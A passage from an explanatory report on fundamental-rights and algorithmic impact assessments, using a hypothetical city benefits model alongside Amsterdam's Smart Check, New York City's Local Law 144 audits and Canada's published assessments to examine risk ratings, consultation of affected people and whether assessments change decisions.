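The city also has duties to the applicants before the FRIA becomes compulsory. Mantelero points out that fundamental rights bind deployers whether or not the Act requires an assessment, and that people can sue over violations. He adds that data protection authorities could use the GDPR to demand an assessment very similar to a FRIA, and that the GDPR has its own penalties for non-compliance.

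### Mantelero's four ratings

The assessor first identifies the rights that the system could affect. For each right, the assessor then rates four things as low, medium, high or very high:

- *Probability* is how likely it is that the harm will occur.
- *Exposure* is how much of the group at risk the harm could reach.
- *Gravity* is how badly the harm would interfere with the right. It depends on how intense the interference is, what follows from it and how long it lasts, and on whether the people affected are especially vulnerable or dependent.
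- *Effort* is how hard it would be to overcome the harm and undo its effects.

The assessor combines probability and exposure into likelihood, and gravity and effort into severity, then combines likelihood and severity to get the risk to that right. Each combination is looked up in a table instead of calculated, because Mantelero thinks effects on rights are too imprecise for numbers. He prefers four levels because a scale without a midpoint makes it harder to settle on an average rating.

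Experts are supposed to design the tables for each case and record their reasons. To keep the example simple, the city uses one invented table for all three steps:

| | Low | Medium | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium | Medium |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | Medium | High |
| **High** | Medium | Medium | High | Very high |
| **Very high** | Medium | High | Very high | Very high |

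The city also sets its own bands for exposure. Up to 5 per cent of the group is low, up to 20 per cent is medium, up to 50 per cent is high, and anything above that is very high.

For the right to social assistance, the harm is that an entitled person goes without her payment. This happens every week, so the probability is very high. It affects 700 of the 9,500 people with correct applications (7.4 per cent), so exposure is medium. In the table, very high probability and medium exposure give a high likelihood. Gravity is very high because some of these people have no other income. The effort needed to reverse the harm is high because the city can pay the arrears but cannot restore a lost home. Severity is therefore very high, and so is the overall risk to this right.

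For non-discrimination, suppose the provider has deleted the birthplace question, but the model still flags 20 per cent of the 1,250 applicants born abroad and 8.6 per cent of the others. The assessor cannot tell how much of this gap comes from real errors, so the probability of discrimination is medium. If the model flagged both groups at the lower rate, it would flag about 143 fewer people born abroad, or 11 per cent of that group, so exposure is also medium. Gravity is high. Effort is also high, because an applicant can't easily find out that the model treats other people differently.

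For data protection, the assessor considers the theft of the database. With the login code in place, the city expects a theft once in fifty years, so the probability is low. But a thief would copy everyone's file, so exposure is very high. Gravity and effort are both medium, since a bank can replace an account number but nobody can make a leaked address secret again.

| | Social assistance | Non-discrimination | Data protection |
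|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Very high | Medium | Low |
| Exposure | Medium | Medium | Very high |
| Likelihood | High | Medium | Medium |
| Gravity | Very high | High | Medium |
| Effort | High | High | Medium |
| Severity | Very high | High | Medium |
| **Risk** | **Very high** | **Medium** | **Medium** |

The exposure rating depends heavily on which group the assessor divides by. If the city had 500,000 residents and the assessor divided the 700 people by all of them, exposure would be 0.14 per cent and the risk rating for social assistance would fall to high. Mantelero warns against this, saying that for a scheme that helps families with three or more children, only those families count towards exposure.

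### What an average would hide

A manager who wants a single rating for the model might number the levels from 1 to 4 and average the three risks. They are rated 4, 2 and 2, so the average is 2.67, which rounds to high, and the single rating no longer shows that the risk to social assistance is very high.

The average can also improve when nothing changes for the people worst affected. Suppose the city splits its database so that a thief can copy only a tenth of the files. Exposure falls to medium and the risk to data protection falls to low. This brings the average to 2.33 and the model's overall rating from high to medium, although nobody receives a payment any sooner. The city could lower the average further, to 2, by adding a low rating for a right that the model hardly affects, such as freedom of assembly.

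Mantelero rejects averages because each right is considered separately in law. A credit-scoring system that discriminates doesn't become acceptable just because it protects personal data well. He suggests showing the ratings side by side on a chart, so that the assessor can see which right needs attention first and compare different designs.

In his method, the assessor considers competing interests only after rating each right. A legal duty or a stronger competing interest may justify a high risk. For example, the city's duty to check claims may justify investigating people. Even then, the rating stays high, so readers can see the risk the city is asking them to accept.

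The assessor then chooses safeguards and rates the risk again. Suppose the city keeps paying people while it investigates them. The only entitled people who then lose money are the 70 whom over-reliant caseworkers wrongly find at fault, or 0.7 per cent of those with correct applications. Exposure falls to low, likelihood to medium and the risk to high.

In this risk matrix, as in others, a real improvement can leave the rating unchanged. If a second caseworker checked every finding and cut the number of people harmed from 70 to 10, the risk would still be rated high, so the city has to report that number as well as the rating.

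The result also depends on who designs the table. If the experts had decided that a high likelihood and a very high severity make a high risk, the initial rating for social assistance would have been high on the same facts. Mantelero addresses this by recording these choices so that others can challenge them. He reports positive feedback on the four ratings from expert meetings in Istanbul and Barcelona and at Turkey's human rights institution. That suggests experts find the method sensible, but it doesn't show that two teams would give the same system the same ratings.

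### The Catalan model

The method has had some practical use in Catalonia, where Mantelero worked with the data protection authority, APDCAT, on a template and four use cases. APDCAT's *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025) says the cases concern education, the management of workers, access to healthcare and welfare services. APDCAT concluded from them that the assessment needs a team with expertise in AI, fundamental rights and risk management, and that an organisation's own experts should be involved throughout. The Catalan government and the Croatian and Basque data protection authorities have adopted the model.

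The cases show that organisations can use the method on real systems. According to Rijo, Mantelero's university said they also showed that an assessment doesn't need long checklists. But an award application naturally presents its subject favourably, and adoption by other authorities isn't evidence that the ratings are accurate.

On 7 October 2026, APDCAT released a free program that takes users through the model. The user describes the system, selects the rights it may affect, gives each right the four ratings and adds safeguards. The program then recalculates the residual risk. It runs on the user's own computer without a remote connection, so a city can use it without sending details of its system elsewhere.

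The program makes it easier to apply the same steps each time, but APDCAT warns that the results depend on the information and assessments the organisation enters. If the city measured exposure against all 500,000 residents, the program could combine the ratings correctly and still understate the risk.

### Should anyone score rights at all?

Some human rights scholars object to measuring effects on rights. Malgieri and Santos (2025), in *Assessing the (severity of) impacts on fundamental rights*, describe a basic disagreement between these scholars and business scholars who think that anything can be quantified. In the traditional legal view, an organisation either respects a right or violates it. If the city doesn't pay 700 people who are legally entitled to their payments, it has violated the rights of each of them, even though it paid 8,800 others. A "medium" rating could make such a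 violation look like a normal part of running the system.

The opposing argument is that a yes-or-no answer doesn't help with design. Suppose the city can afford to fix only two of ten problems, or has to choose between a design that stops payments for two days and one that stops them for two months. A lawyer might conclude that both designs interfere with the same right, but the city would still need to know that the longer stop is much worse.

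Malgieri and Santos take this side, but start from rights rather than damage. They place interferences with rights on a spectrum from ordinary social contact to outright violation, and argue that assessors can and should measure where each one falls. They think counting only harm or damage is too narrow. For example, if the city investigates someone because of her birthplace and clears her the same day, she may lose no money, but the city has still treated her unequally.

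Malgieri and Santos also say that existing methods often rely on vague or circular terms such as "gravity" and "intensity". Mantelero leaves much of the rating to experts who know the case law. Malgieri and Santos accept that this is necessary, but say those experts have no solid and detailed guidance on how to do it. They propose a catalogue of more specific parameters, covering objective effects and people's own perceptions, as well as impacts on individuals, groups and society. This would give two assessors more to agree on than the word "gravity", but they would still have to decide how much each parameter counts.

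In *Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence Systems on Fundamental Rights*, Cosentini, Pollicino and colleagues propose a more quantitative method called FRIAct. A questionnaire about the system's purpose, technology and affected groups produces a risk indicator. A matrix then rates the severity and probability of the effects on each right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and converts these ratings into a score. The final score for each right combines the risk indicator with the matrix score. The method is "semi-quantitative" because its numbers are derived from qualitative judgements.

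The method's designers tried it on LoanLens, a credit-scoring system that combines a conventional machine-learning model with a generative AI tool to support decisions. Numerical scores make it easy to compare two versions of a system or follow one over time, but they can suggest more precision than the judgements behind them contain. If an assessor replaces "low" and "high" with 1 and 3, the second harm isn't necessarily three times as bad. Because the designers ran the trial themselves, it shows how to produce the scores but not whether other people would reach the same ones.

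Whether an assessor may grade the effect on a single right is a separate question from whether a good grade for one right may offset a bad grade for another. Mantelero disagrees with Cosentini and colleagues about numbers, but both methods give a separate result for each right. The objection to trading one right against another therefore applies much more strongly to Canada's total, or to an average, than to either method.

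The worry that a grade makes violations look acceptable is harder to answer. The best answer is probably that in the Dutch assessment, the team applies the specific law before it grades anything. Suppose the law required the city to keep paying people until it decided their claims. Stopping a payment during an investigation would then be illegal whatever its rating, and the city would need ratings only to choose among the designs that the law allows.

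## Who decides what counts as harm, and how are affected people consulted?

The city can rate only the harms on its list. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* that what goes on the list is a choice. They use *harm* for what happens to people and *impact* for the measurable substitute that an organisation agrees to answer for, so whoever chooses the substitute shapes the result.

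In an environmental assessment, for example, the assessor estimates how much a project would pollute a river. The harm is that people fall ill or lose their crops, and chemists and doctors have to link the pollution to that harm. The link they draw can be wrong, as when regulators permitted levels of lead exposure later found to damage children's thinking and behaviour.

Metcalf and colleagues also describe a model that Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicts whether someone will report the child again and whether the authorities will take the child into care. Both outcomes reflect how other people respond to a family. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks objected that the model can miss children whose abuse never reaches the records, and that it learns the biases of the agencies that keep those records. An assessor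 who checked only how well the model predicts the two outcomes would miss both problems.

In the benefits example, three people could see the same payments stop and record different harms:

| Who keeps the record | What they might record |
|---|---|
| The city's finance manager | 200 faulty applications missed; 21,000 euros of staff time spent on complaints |
| A caseworker | A page to write for each applicant they clear; distressed callers; blame if a cleared claim later proves faulty |
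| An applicant | A late fee on the rent; money borrowed from a sister; shame at being treated as a cheat; a decision not to apply again |

All three records can be accurate. The manager's is the easiest to compile because the city already keeps those figures. Metcalf and colleagues make a similar point about US fairness research, which has concentrated on groups protected by employment discrimination law. They attribute this partly to companies wanting to limit their liability and agencies wanting to show compliance.

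The last item in the applicant's record could make the measured impact look better. If 400 people with correct claims decide not to apply, they go without money they are entitled to, and 9,100 correct applications remain. At the same error rate, the city then wrongly stops about 670 payments instead of 700.

The city could look for missing harms with a more thorough assessment, but it would then have to ask whether that assessment was complete. Metcalf and colleagues call this the *assessor's regress* and argue that more measurement cannot end it. It ends when people with different knowledge agree that the list of harms is adequate, and a body with legitimate authority, which they call a *forum*, can question the assessment and demand changes.

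An organisation that judges its own impact assessment can follow a respectable method and still leave out the main harm. In 2018 Facebook hired a consulting firm to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. The consultants worked through internationally recognised rights and found, for example, that Facebook might fail to remove accounts used to incite violence. According to Metcalf and colleagues, their report omitted the refugee crisis in which 650,000 Rohingya fled to Bangladesh, although critics accused Facebook of contributing to it. Facebook removed accounts linked to the military, partly because of the assessment, but no outside body could require it to do more.

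### Finding people who never use the system

Caseworkers use the benefits model, so a survey of its users would not reach applicants. To find the other people it affects, the assessor can trace what happens when an applicant's payment stops. Her children may eat less, her sister may lend her money, her landlord may have to wait for the rent, and a local charity may have another person to help. People who have stopped applying are harder to find because they no longer appear in the city's files, but a housing adviser or a charity may know some of them.

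Data protection assessments can easily miss people whom an AI system may affect if it holds no data about them, so *Algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), a proposal from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, encourages developers to involve these people too.

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, also has a process for consulting people. In the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026), it has five steps:

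1. Identify the groups that the system may affect, or that may affect it. Assessors should consider including people at disproportionate risk, people who are especially vulnerable, and people with little influence over the system.
2. Consider how the assessors' own backgrounds limit what they notice. A team of officials on monthly salaries may never have had to explain a late rent payment.
3. Set objectives for the consultation.
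4. Choose a method that suits the participants. A meeting at city hall on a Tuesday morning would exclude many people who work shifts.
5. Carry out the consultation and document it.

The process normally comes after a first analysis of the risks and before the detailed assessment. It is optional, and the authority or project team decides whether to consult, whom to invite and how. Participants have no vote or veto, but the Council of Europe suggests publishing the findings and making particular people or units responsible for following up on safeguards. The April 2026 edition of the guidance did not yet include the detailed questions and examples for this process, and the Council of Europe has given the responsible committee until 31 December 2026 to complete the guidance.

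### Interviews and panels

Interviews suit experiences that people would not describe in front of their neighbours, such as borrowing money for food. Even a small number of interviews can uncover common harms. If one in ten wrongly flagged applicants has had an eviction notice, interviewing 20 applicants chosen at random from that group gives an 88 per cent chance of including at least one who has. For a harm that happens to one in a hundred, the chance is only 18 per cent, so the city would also need to search its complaints and appeals.

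A panel is better for comparing designs because its members can respond to each other. Suppose the city offers to keep paying people while it investigates them. An applicant who is sure of her claim may welcome this. Another, who finds the form confusing, may worry about repaying 1,600 euros if the city decides against him two months later. The city might not think of that debt as a harm until a panel member mentions it.

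Both methods are most useful before the city signs a contract, while it can still change the design or decide not to buy the model. But neither gives participants any power unless the city connects their evidence to a decision.

### A panel with a committee behind it

The Ada Lovelace Institute designed such a connection for the National Medical Imaging Platform, a planned collection of scans and X-rays from the UK's National Health Service (NHS). Developers who wanted the images to train or test AI would first have to complete an impact assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *NMIP algorithmic impact assessment* (2022), the guide for applicants, sets out seven steps:

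1. The developer's team spends three to five hours identifying possible harms, using best-case and worst-case scenarios.
2. The team applies for the images, and a data access committee does a first screening.
3. Patients and members of the public discuss the project at a workshop organised by the NHS AI Lab. Each workshop covers only one project, and members of the developer's team can attend to hear their views.
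4. The team revises its assessment.
5. The committee decides whether to grant access. It reads the revised assessment and a separate account of the workshop by a rapporteur whom the NHS appoints.
6. The NHS publishes the assessment if the application succeeds.
7. The team revisits the assessment after two years, or sooner if the system's purpose or users change significantly.

The patients advise the committee, which makes the decision. Their advice has some influence because the committee controls something the developer needs, and because the rapporteur's account lets the committee check the discussion without relying on the developer's version. The city could copy this by having a committee outside the benefits office hear from applicants before approving the contract.

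Unsuccessful applicants can choose whether to publish, so outsiders might never see the projects that worried the patients most. A larger problem is the lack of evidence, because the platform did not exist when the Ada Lovelace Institute published its proposal. The institute described the proposal as a case study in designing an assessment, which someone would still have to try out and evaluate.

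### The Impact-AI audit

In *Impact Matters!*, Züger, State and Winter (2026) propose that outsiders assess a system once it is in use. They developed their Impact-AI method with two campaigning organisations, Greenpeace and Economy for the Common Good, mainly for projects that claim to benefit society or the environment. The project's owner must agree to the audit.

The auditors first read the project's documents and speak to independent experts in the field. They then hold at least four interviews, two with an organisational lead and two with a technical lead. The interview guides contain 218 questions on 68 topics, including how people can complain and whether affected groups helped design the system. The auditors then rate the project on 32 criteria, using five colours from red to green, and present the results in a form the public can discuss.

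The auditors interview users and affected people only if this seems necessary and relevant. For the benefits model it clearly would be. A city official could truthfully say that applicants can complain by telephone, while an applicant might add that nobody answers. An audit at this stage comes too late for people who have already missed their rent, but they can describe their experience rather than predict it.

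The auditors cannot order changes and do not check whether a project complies with the law. Züger and colleagues hope that project owners will learn from the results and that a larger set of comparable audits will support wider demands for change. They had completed two audits when they wrote the paper and planned to cover 15 projects.

### Can a language model stand in for affected people?

Interviews take time, so researchers have tried simulating the people concerned. *Who Sees the Risk?* (Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues, 2025) studied three invented systems: one that decides whether patients need surgery, a self-driving vehicle, and one that blocks suspicious bank transactions. For each, a language model listed nine kinds of *stakeholder*, meaning people who use the system or are affected by it. The researchers then described the system from each stakeholder's position, for example as a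 tool that surgeons use, and had a language model pick out the relevant risks from a standard list.

They reworded each description in six ways. A risk counted for a stakeholder only if the model picked it for every rewording that produced any risks. They recorded a conflict whenever one stakeholder had a risk that another did not.

| System | Stakeholders | Risks | Risks in conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
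| Fraud detection | 8 | 30 | 20 (about 67%) |
| Self-driving vehicle | 9 | 25 | 14 (56%) |
| Surgery decisions | 9 | 47 | 10 (21%) |

The fraud system has only eight stakeholders because the model found no risks for the ninth, and the researchers dropped it.

These percentages are hard to interpret because the strict rule can produce conflicts by chance. Suppose the model labels a risk as relevant to all nine stakeholders, except for random errors in 1 per cent of descriptions. With six rewordings per stakeholder, there are 54 descriptions, so the rule would record a conflict about 42 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99⁵⁴), even though the stakeholders' positions made no difference. The measure also treats a split of one against eight the same as four against five.

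The study's map of reasons is its more useful part. Another program summarises each judgement as a rule with an "if" part, which supports the judgement, and a "despite" part, which counts against it. The researchers then look for pairs in which one stakeholder's "if" resembles another's "despite". For instance, one stakeholder may see no risk if a person reviews every decision, while another sees a risk despite that review. An interactive chart connects the two with a line, and readers can click on either to see the full reasons.

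Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that simulated stakeholders may not capture the complexity and unpredictability of real situations, and that their method allows only two ratings, "risk" and "not a risk". They suggest adding real people's views and graded levels of risk in future. The city could use a simulation as a cheap way to prepare interview questions or notice a group it had forgotten. The simulation should not count as consultation, because a simulated applicant has no real experiences, such as dealing with a landlord, to report.

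### Explaining an assessment to the public

People consulted about an AI system need to understand it, but a full impact assessment may be long and technical. *Impact Assessment Card* (Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues, 2025) presents a short summary designed with the help of 12 people in three focus groups. The card describes the system's purpose, data, accuracy and benefits, lists its risks beside the measures against them, and gives contact details for reporting problems.

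An online study tested the card with 235 people in the US. Of these, 105 were members of the public who matched the country's population by age, sex and race. Each participant used the card for one invented system and a full report for another. The systems were a supermarket checkout that recognises customers' faces and a camera that reads number plates in the car park. Participants then wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. Developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, while members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system.

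| Group | Participants | Email quality out of 5, report → card | Average time, report → card | Preferred the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 65 | 2.17 → 3.53 | 7 min 40 s → 6 min 5 s | 58% |
| Compliance experts | 65 | 2.31 → 3.59 | 9 min 55 s → 7 min 24 s | 58% |
| Members of the public | 105 | 1.91 → 2.92 | 6 min 34 s → 5 min 26 s | 70% |

With the card, all three groups wrote better emails in less time. This is encouraging for a city that wants applicants to respond to a proposal in their own words. But two of the researchers marked the emails, although they didn't know which ones had been written with the card. They also gave marks for discussing risks and measures against them, which the card presents side by side. The test therefore shows that people can find and use the card's arguments more easily, but not that they understand the system better or reach a better decision.

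Some participants found the card too simple, and Bogucka and colleagues say it should not replace the full report. If the city's report omits a harm, such as the late rent, the card will omit it too. The city should therefore interview some applicants before it writes a card, and then use the card to consult others.

### Objections to consultation

A city that asks benefit recipients for their views, as Amsterdam did, can still go ahead with its original plan. Participants may then give the plan some legitimacy without improving it. The best protection against this is to decide in advance what the consultation can change. The city could promise to answer every recommendation in writing before it signs the contract, and give an outside committee the power to refuse approval. If the contract is already signed and nothing can change, explaining the plan to applicants would be more honest than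 consulting them.

Consultation can also mean unpaid work for people with little money, while the officials and consultants in the room are paid. Metcalf and colleagues say that organisations must acknowledge and pay for the expertise of affected communities. Paying 12 applicants 25 euros an hour for two three-hour sessions would cost 1,800 euros, slightly more than the 1,600 euros that one applicant goes without during an investigation. The city would need to ensure that the fee didn't reduce their benefits. It should also first read the complaints it has already received, so that people don't have to repeat painful stories.

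Volunteers for a panel are likely to have more free time and confidence than other applicants. Random selection removes that bias, but only 7 per cent of applicants are wrongly flagged, so a random panel of ten has a 48 per cent chance of including none of them. The city can instead choose people for their relevant experience, which researchers call *purposive sampling*. Such a panel cannot show how common a harm is, but it can identify harms to investigate. One applicant is enough to put late rent on the list, and the city can then use a larger random sample to find out how many others had the same problem.

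Experts know more about law and technology, and some questions should stay with them. Majority support on a panel for closer checks on people born abroad would not make discrimination lawful, and applicants can't tell whether a test set is large enough. But a lawyer or a data scientist may not know that the appeal letter usually arrives after the rent is due. Metcalf and colleagues argue that no group knows enough alone, including regulators, companies, outside investigators and affected communities. It makes sense for applicants to describe what happens to them and which outcomes they find worst, while specialists check the law, the causes and the numbers.

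### Recording disagreement

After all this, the participants may still disagree. Suppose the city asks how serious it is to go two months without a payment if the city later pays the arrears:

| Participant | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | Medium | The city pays everything it owes in the end |
| Caseworker | High | Most people can borrow, but some have nobody to ask |
| Applicant | Very high | The landlord will not wait for the arrears |

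The average is high, so a report that gave only this rating would look as if everyone agreed with the caseworker.

The report can print the three rows instead and separate disagreements about facts from disagreements about values. The "if" and "despite" rules from the simulation study help with this, even with real people. The manager gives a lower rating because of the arrears, while the applicant gives the highest rating despite them. Part of their dispute is factual, since the city can find out how often landlords begin an eviction within two months. If the manager and the applicant still disagree once they know this, the report should say that they weigh the same harm differently.

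Applicants will also disagree with each other. If seven panel members want payments to continue during an investigation and three fear ending up in debt, "applicants support continued payment" is a poor summary. Recording both groups' reasons may help someone notice that the city could let each applicant choose.

Metcalf and colleagues emphasize consensus, mainly about whether the assessment covers enough of the possible harms. This is compatible with publishing disagreements, because people can agree that late rent belongs on the list without agreeing on how serious it is. The official who makes the decision can then state which view they followed and why, so that the applicants know what to challenge. Each participant should also check their own row before publication, because an editor who shortened the applicant's reason to "temporary financial inconvenience" would replace her opinion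 with the finance manager's.

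## Do impact assessments change what is built and used?

An impact assessment does some good only if the organisation changes its plans because of it and fewer people come to harm. A city could interview applicants, rate every harm and publish the disagreements, and still buy the same model and stop the same payments as it would have without the assessment. Researchers have mostly studied whether organisations complete assessments at all, which is easier to count.

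The most detailed evidence on a single system comes from Amsterdam, which built a model much like the one in the benefits example. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined it with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. The Pulitzer Center republished the MIT Technology Review story as *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), and Lighthouse Reports explains the analysis in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

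### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can ask for bank records or visit people's homes. By the city's figures, more than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find more errors among them, and projected savings of 2.4 million euros a year.

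The model scored applications on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and number of addresses. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes. It also chose a type of model whose scores people can trace back to each characteristic, so opacity was not the main problem. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations.

*Researchworthiness*, the public entry for Smart Check in the government's Algorithm Register, lists a data protection impact assessment, the Dutch human rights assessment (IAMA) and an ethical guide. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

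In the autumn of 2021, city staff first presented the plan to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients, advocates and others who represent recipients' interests. After the council commented, the city used fewer variables and dropped some that could cause bias, including age. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and should end. It called the model disproportionate, since only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead with the experiment.

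In May 2022 the data team ran the first version on about a year of recent applications. Investigators rechecked the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives results for this first version by nationality:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
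| Wrongly flagged, as a share of people flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants do worse on every line except the last, where Dutch applicants do worse. The lines conflict because, in these data, investigators judged a larger share of non-Dutch applications worth investigating (about 60 per cent, against 47 per cent of Dutch ones). The city wanted to spread needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group that the model wrongly flagged. By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one. Men also did worse than women.

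The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which organisations rarely do before they bring in a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the team changed how much each old case counted in training. Cases that deserved investigation counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if the applicant had a Western one. For cases that needed no investigation, the team did the reverse. This weakened the link in the training data between having a non-Western nationality and deserving investigation. The gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers.

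Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been advising the city informally, warned that equal results by nationality could still hide discrimination against smaller groups, such as women with a migration background. Lighthouse Reports later found a similar problem with parents, who were already more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged. The correction for nationality widened that gap, and the city had not tested for bias against parents.

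### The pilot and the decision to stop

From June to August 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, although the aim was to flag fewer, and was no better at finding the applications that deserved investigation. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants did worse than non-Dutch ones.

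The threshold was probably too low for ordinary applicants, which would explain the excess flags. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of people in practice. The city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may be chance. If half of the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 18.3 per cent of them and 15 per cent of the men, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference would run from just below zero to about 7 percentage points. Lighthouse Reports gives no margin of error for the real difference.

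In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later said it would have been very hard for him to justify a pilot whose algorithm showed enormous bias, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. The project team had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city roughly estimated that it had spent 500,000 euros, plus 35,000 euros on Deloitte's contract.

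| Check | What it caught | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews by the data protection officer, the commission and Deloitte | Nothing that held up the project | The failures in the pilot |
| Participation Council | Variables that could cause bias; doubts about whether the model was proportionate | Which groups the model would wrongly flag |
| Bias test of the first version | Wrong flags for men and non-Dutch applicants; the caseworkers' own bias | Wrong flags for parents |
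| Repeat test after the correction | A much smaller gap by nationality | The reversal in live use; the wider gap for parents |
| Live pilot | Too many flags, no better accuracy, wrong flags for women and Dutch applicants | Wrong flags for parents |
| Journalists' analysis | Wrong flags for parents | Combinations such as migrant mothers, because the figures covered one characteristic at a time |

Neither published account attributes any change in the model to the data protection assessment or the IAMA. The Participation Council's comments and the bias test led to the changes, and the pilot led to the decision to stop. This is fairly good evidence that testing can change a decision, at least where the city has said in advance what the model must achieve and an official is accountable for the result. The case offers little support for assessments on paper, since all the approvals came before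 the model failed.

It is also unclear whether applicants were better off after the city went back to screening by caseworkers. The city's own test had found the caseworkers to be biased, and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias. The pilot does not show whether the model or the caseworkers did more harm. The Pulitzer Center describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports, the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two.

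### New York City's audit law

Amsterdam chose to assess its model, but New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to carry out one kind of assessment since July 2023. An employer that uses certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, and must publish the results and tell applicants about the tool. The audit is much narrower than an impact assessment, because it only compares how the tool treats people of different races and sexes.

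Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked what 391 employers had published by the autumn of 2023. They had 155 students search the employers' websites as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (5 per cent) had published an audit.

The other 95 per cent did not necessarily break the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including human ones. If an employer gives the tool's score half of the weight, and the interview and references a quarter each, the law applies. If the employer gives the score and the interview 40 per cent each, the law may not apply to the same tool. Employers decide for themselves whether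 the law covers their tool, and outsiders cannot see how they decided. The compliance rate could therefore be anywhere from 5 per cent, if all 267 employers used a covered tool, to 100 per cent, if only the 14 did.

Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders cannot tell whether a missing audit is a violation. They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

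The published results were suspiciously good. The audits compare groups' selection rates as the 80 per cent rule does, and only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. In interviews for a related study, people in the audit industry said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail this test, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. If 40 of 100 audits had bad results, and employers published all 60 good audits but only four of the bad ones, 60 of the 64 published audits would be good.

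Employers have a reason not to publish. The law sets no limit on how biased a tool may be, but a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone sue the employer under other laws. The fine for not publishing is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

Later official findings suggest that enforcement did little to change these incentives. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025. The Comptroller published the audit in December 2025 and judged enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The problems included the handling of complaints and inaccurate checks on employers. The Comptroller's press release, reprinted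 by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), describes a particular difficulty in detecting violations by employers that had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Wright and colleagues could not classify these employers either.

The law changed what at least one employer used. The employer told the researchers that it had stopped using its automated tools for jobs in New York City but kept using them elsewhere. It is unclear whether this gave its New York applicants a fairer chance, because the law does not require anyone to measure bias in human recruiters.

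New York's public bodies also have wide discretion over what they report. State agencies were sometimes unsure which of their tools the state's AI policy covered, and the motor vehicles department exempted its facial recognition system from review, according to BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight Across New York State*. None of the audited agencies regularly tested its AI for accuracy or bias. New York City also relies on its agencies to report their own tools, City & State (2026) reported in August. The city responded that its latest annual report had documented a record number of tools.

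### Canada's published assessments

Canada's rule allows less secrecy because federal departments must publish their Algorithmic Impact Assessments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to finish each assessment before the system goes into use and update it when the system changes.

Departments were slow to start submitting assessments. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reports that early on, the only assessment submitted was the Treasury Board's own. The immigration department had published seven by December 2023, according to *CIMM* (2023), Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's answer to a question in Parliament. Kaye (2024) reported in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* that the total for all departments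 had reached 22 by August 2024.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in the government's AI register, which opened in November 2025 and covers 42 departments and agencies. Dividing the 22 assessments by 409 would not give a compliance rate, because the two counts are more than a year apart and the register includes early projects that nobody uses yet. About 86 per cent of the systems are for internal use, and not all of the remaining 57 or so help to make decisions about people. The assessment duty also covers automated systems that don't use AI. As in New York, there is no figure for how many systems should have an assessment.

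The register could have supplied that number, but the fields that Das and colleagues describe cover each system's purpose, users, developer and data sources, not whether the department has assessed it. They also found that entries contain little about the judgement staff must use, the training they need or how they deal with uncertain outputs. They conclude that such a register offers "visibility without contestability". An entry for the benefits model, for example, could list the provider and the data but omit that caseworkers can confirm a flag with one click.

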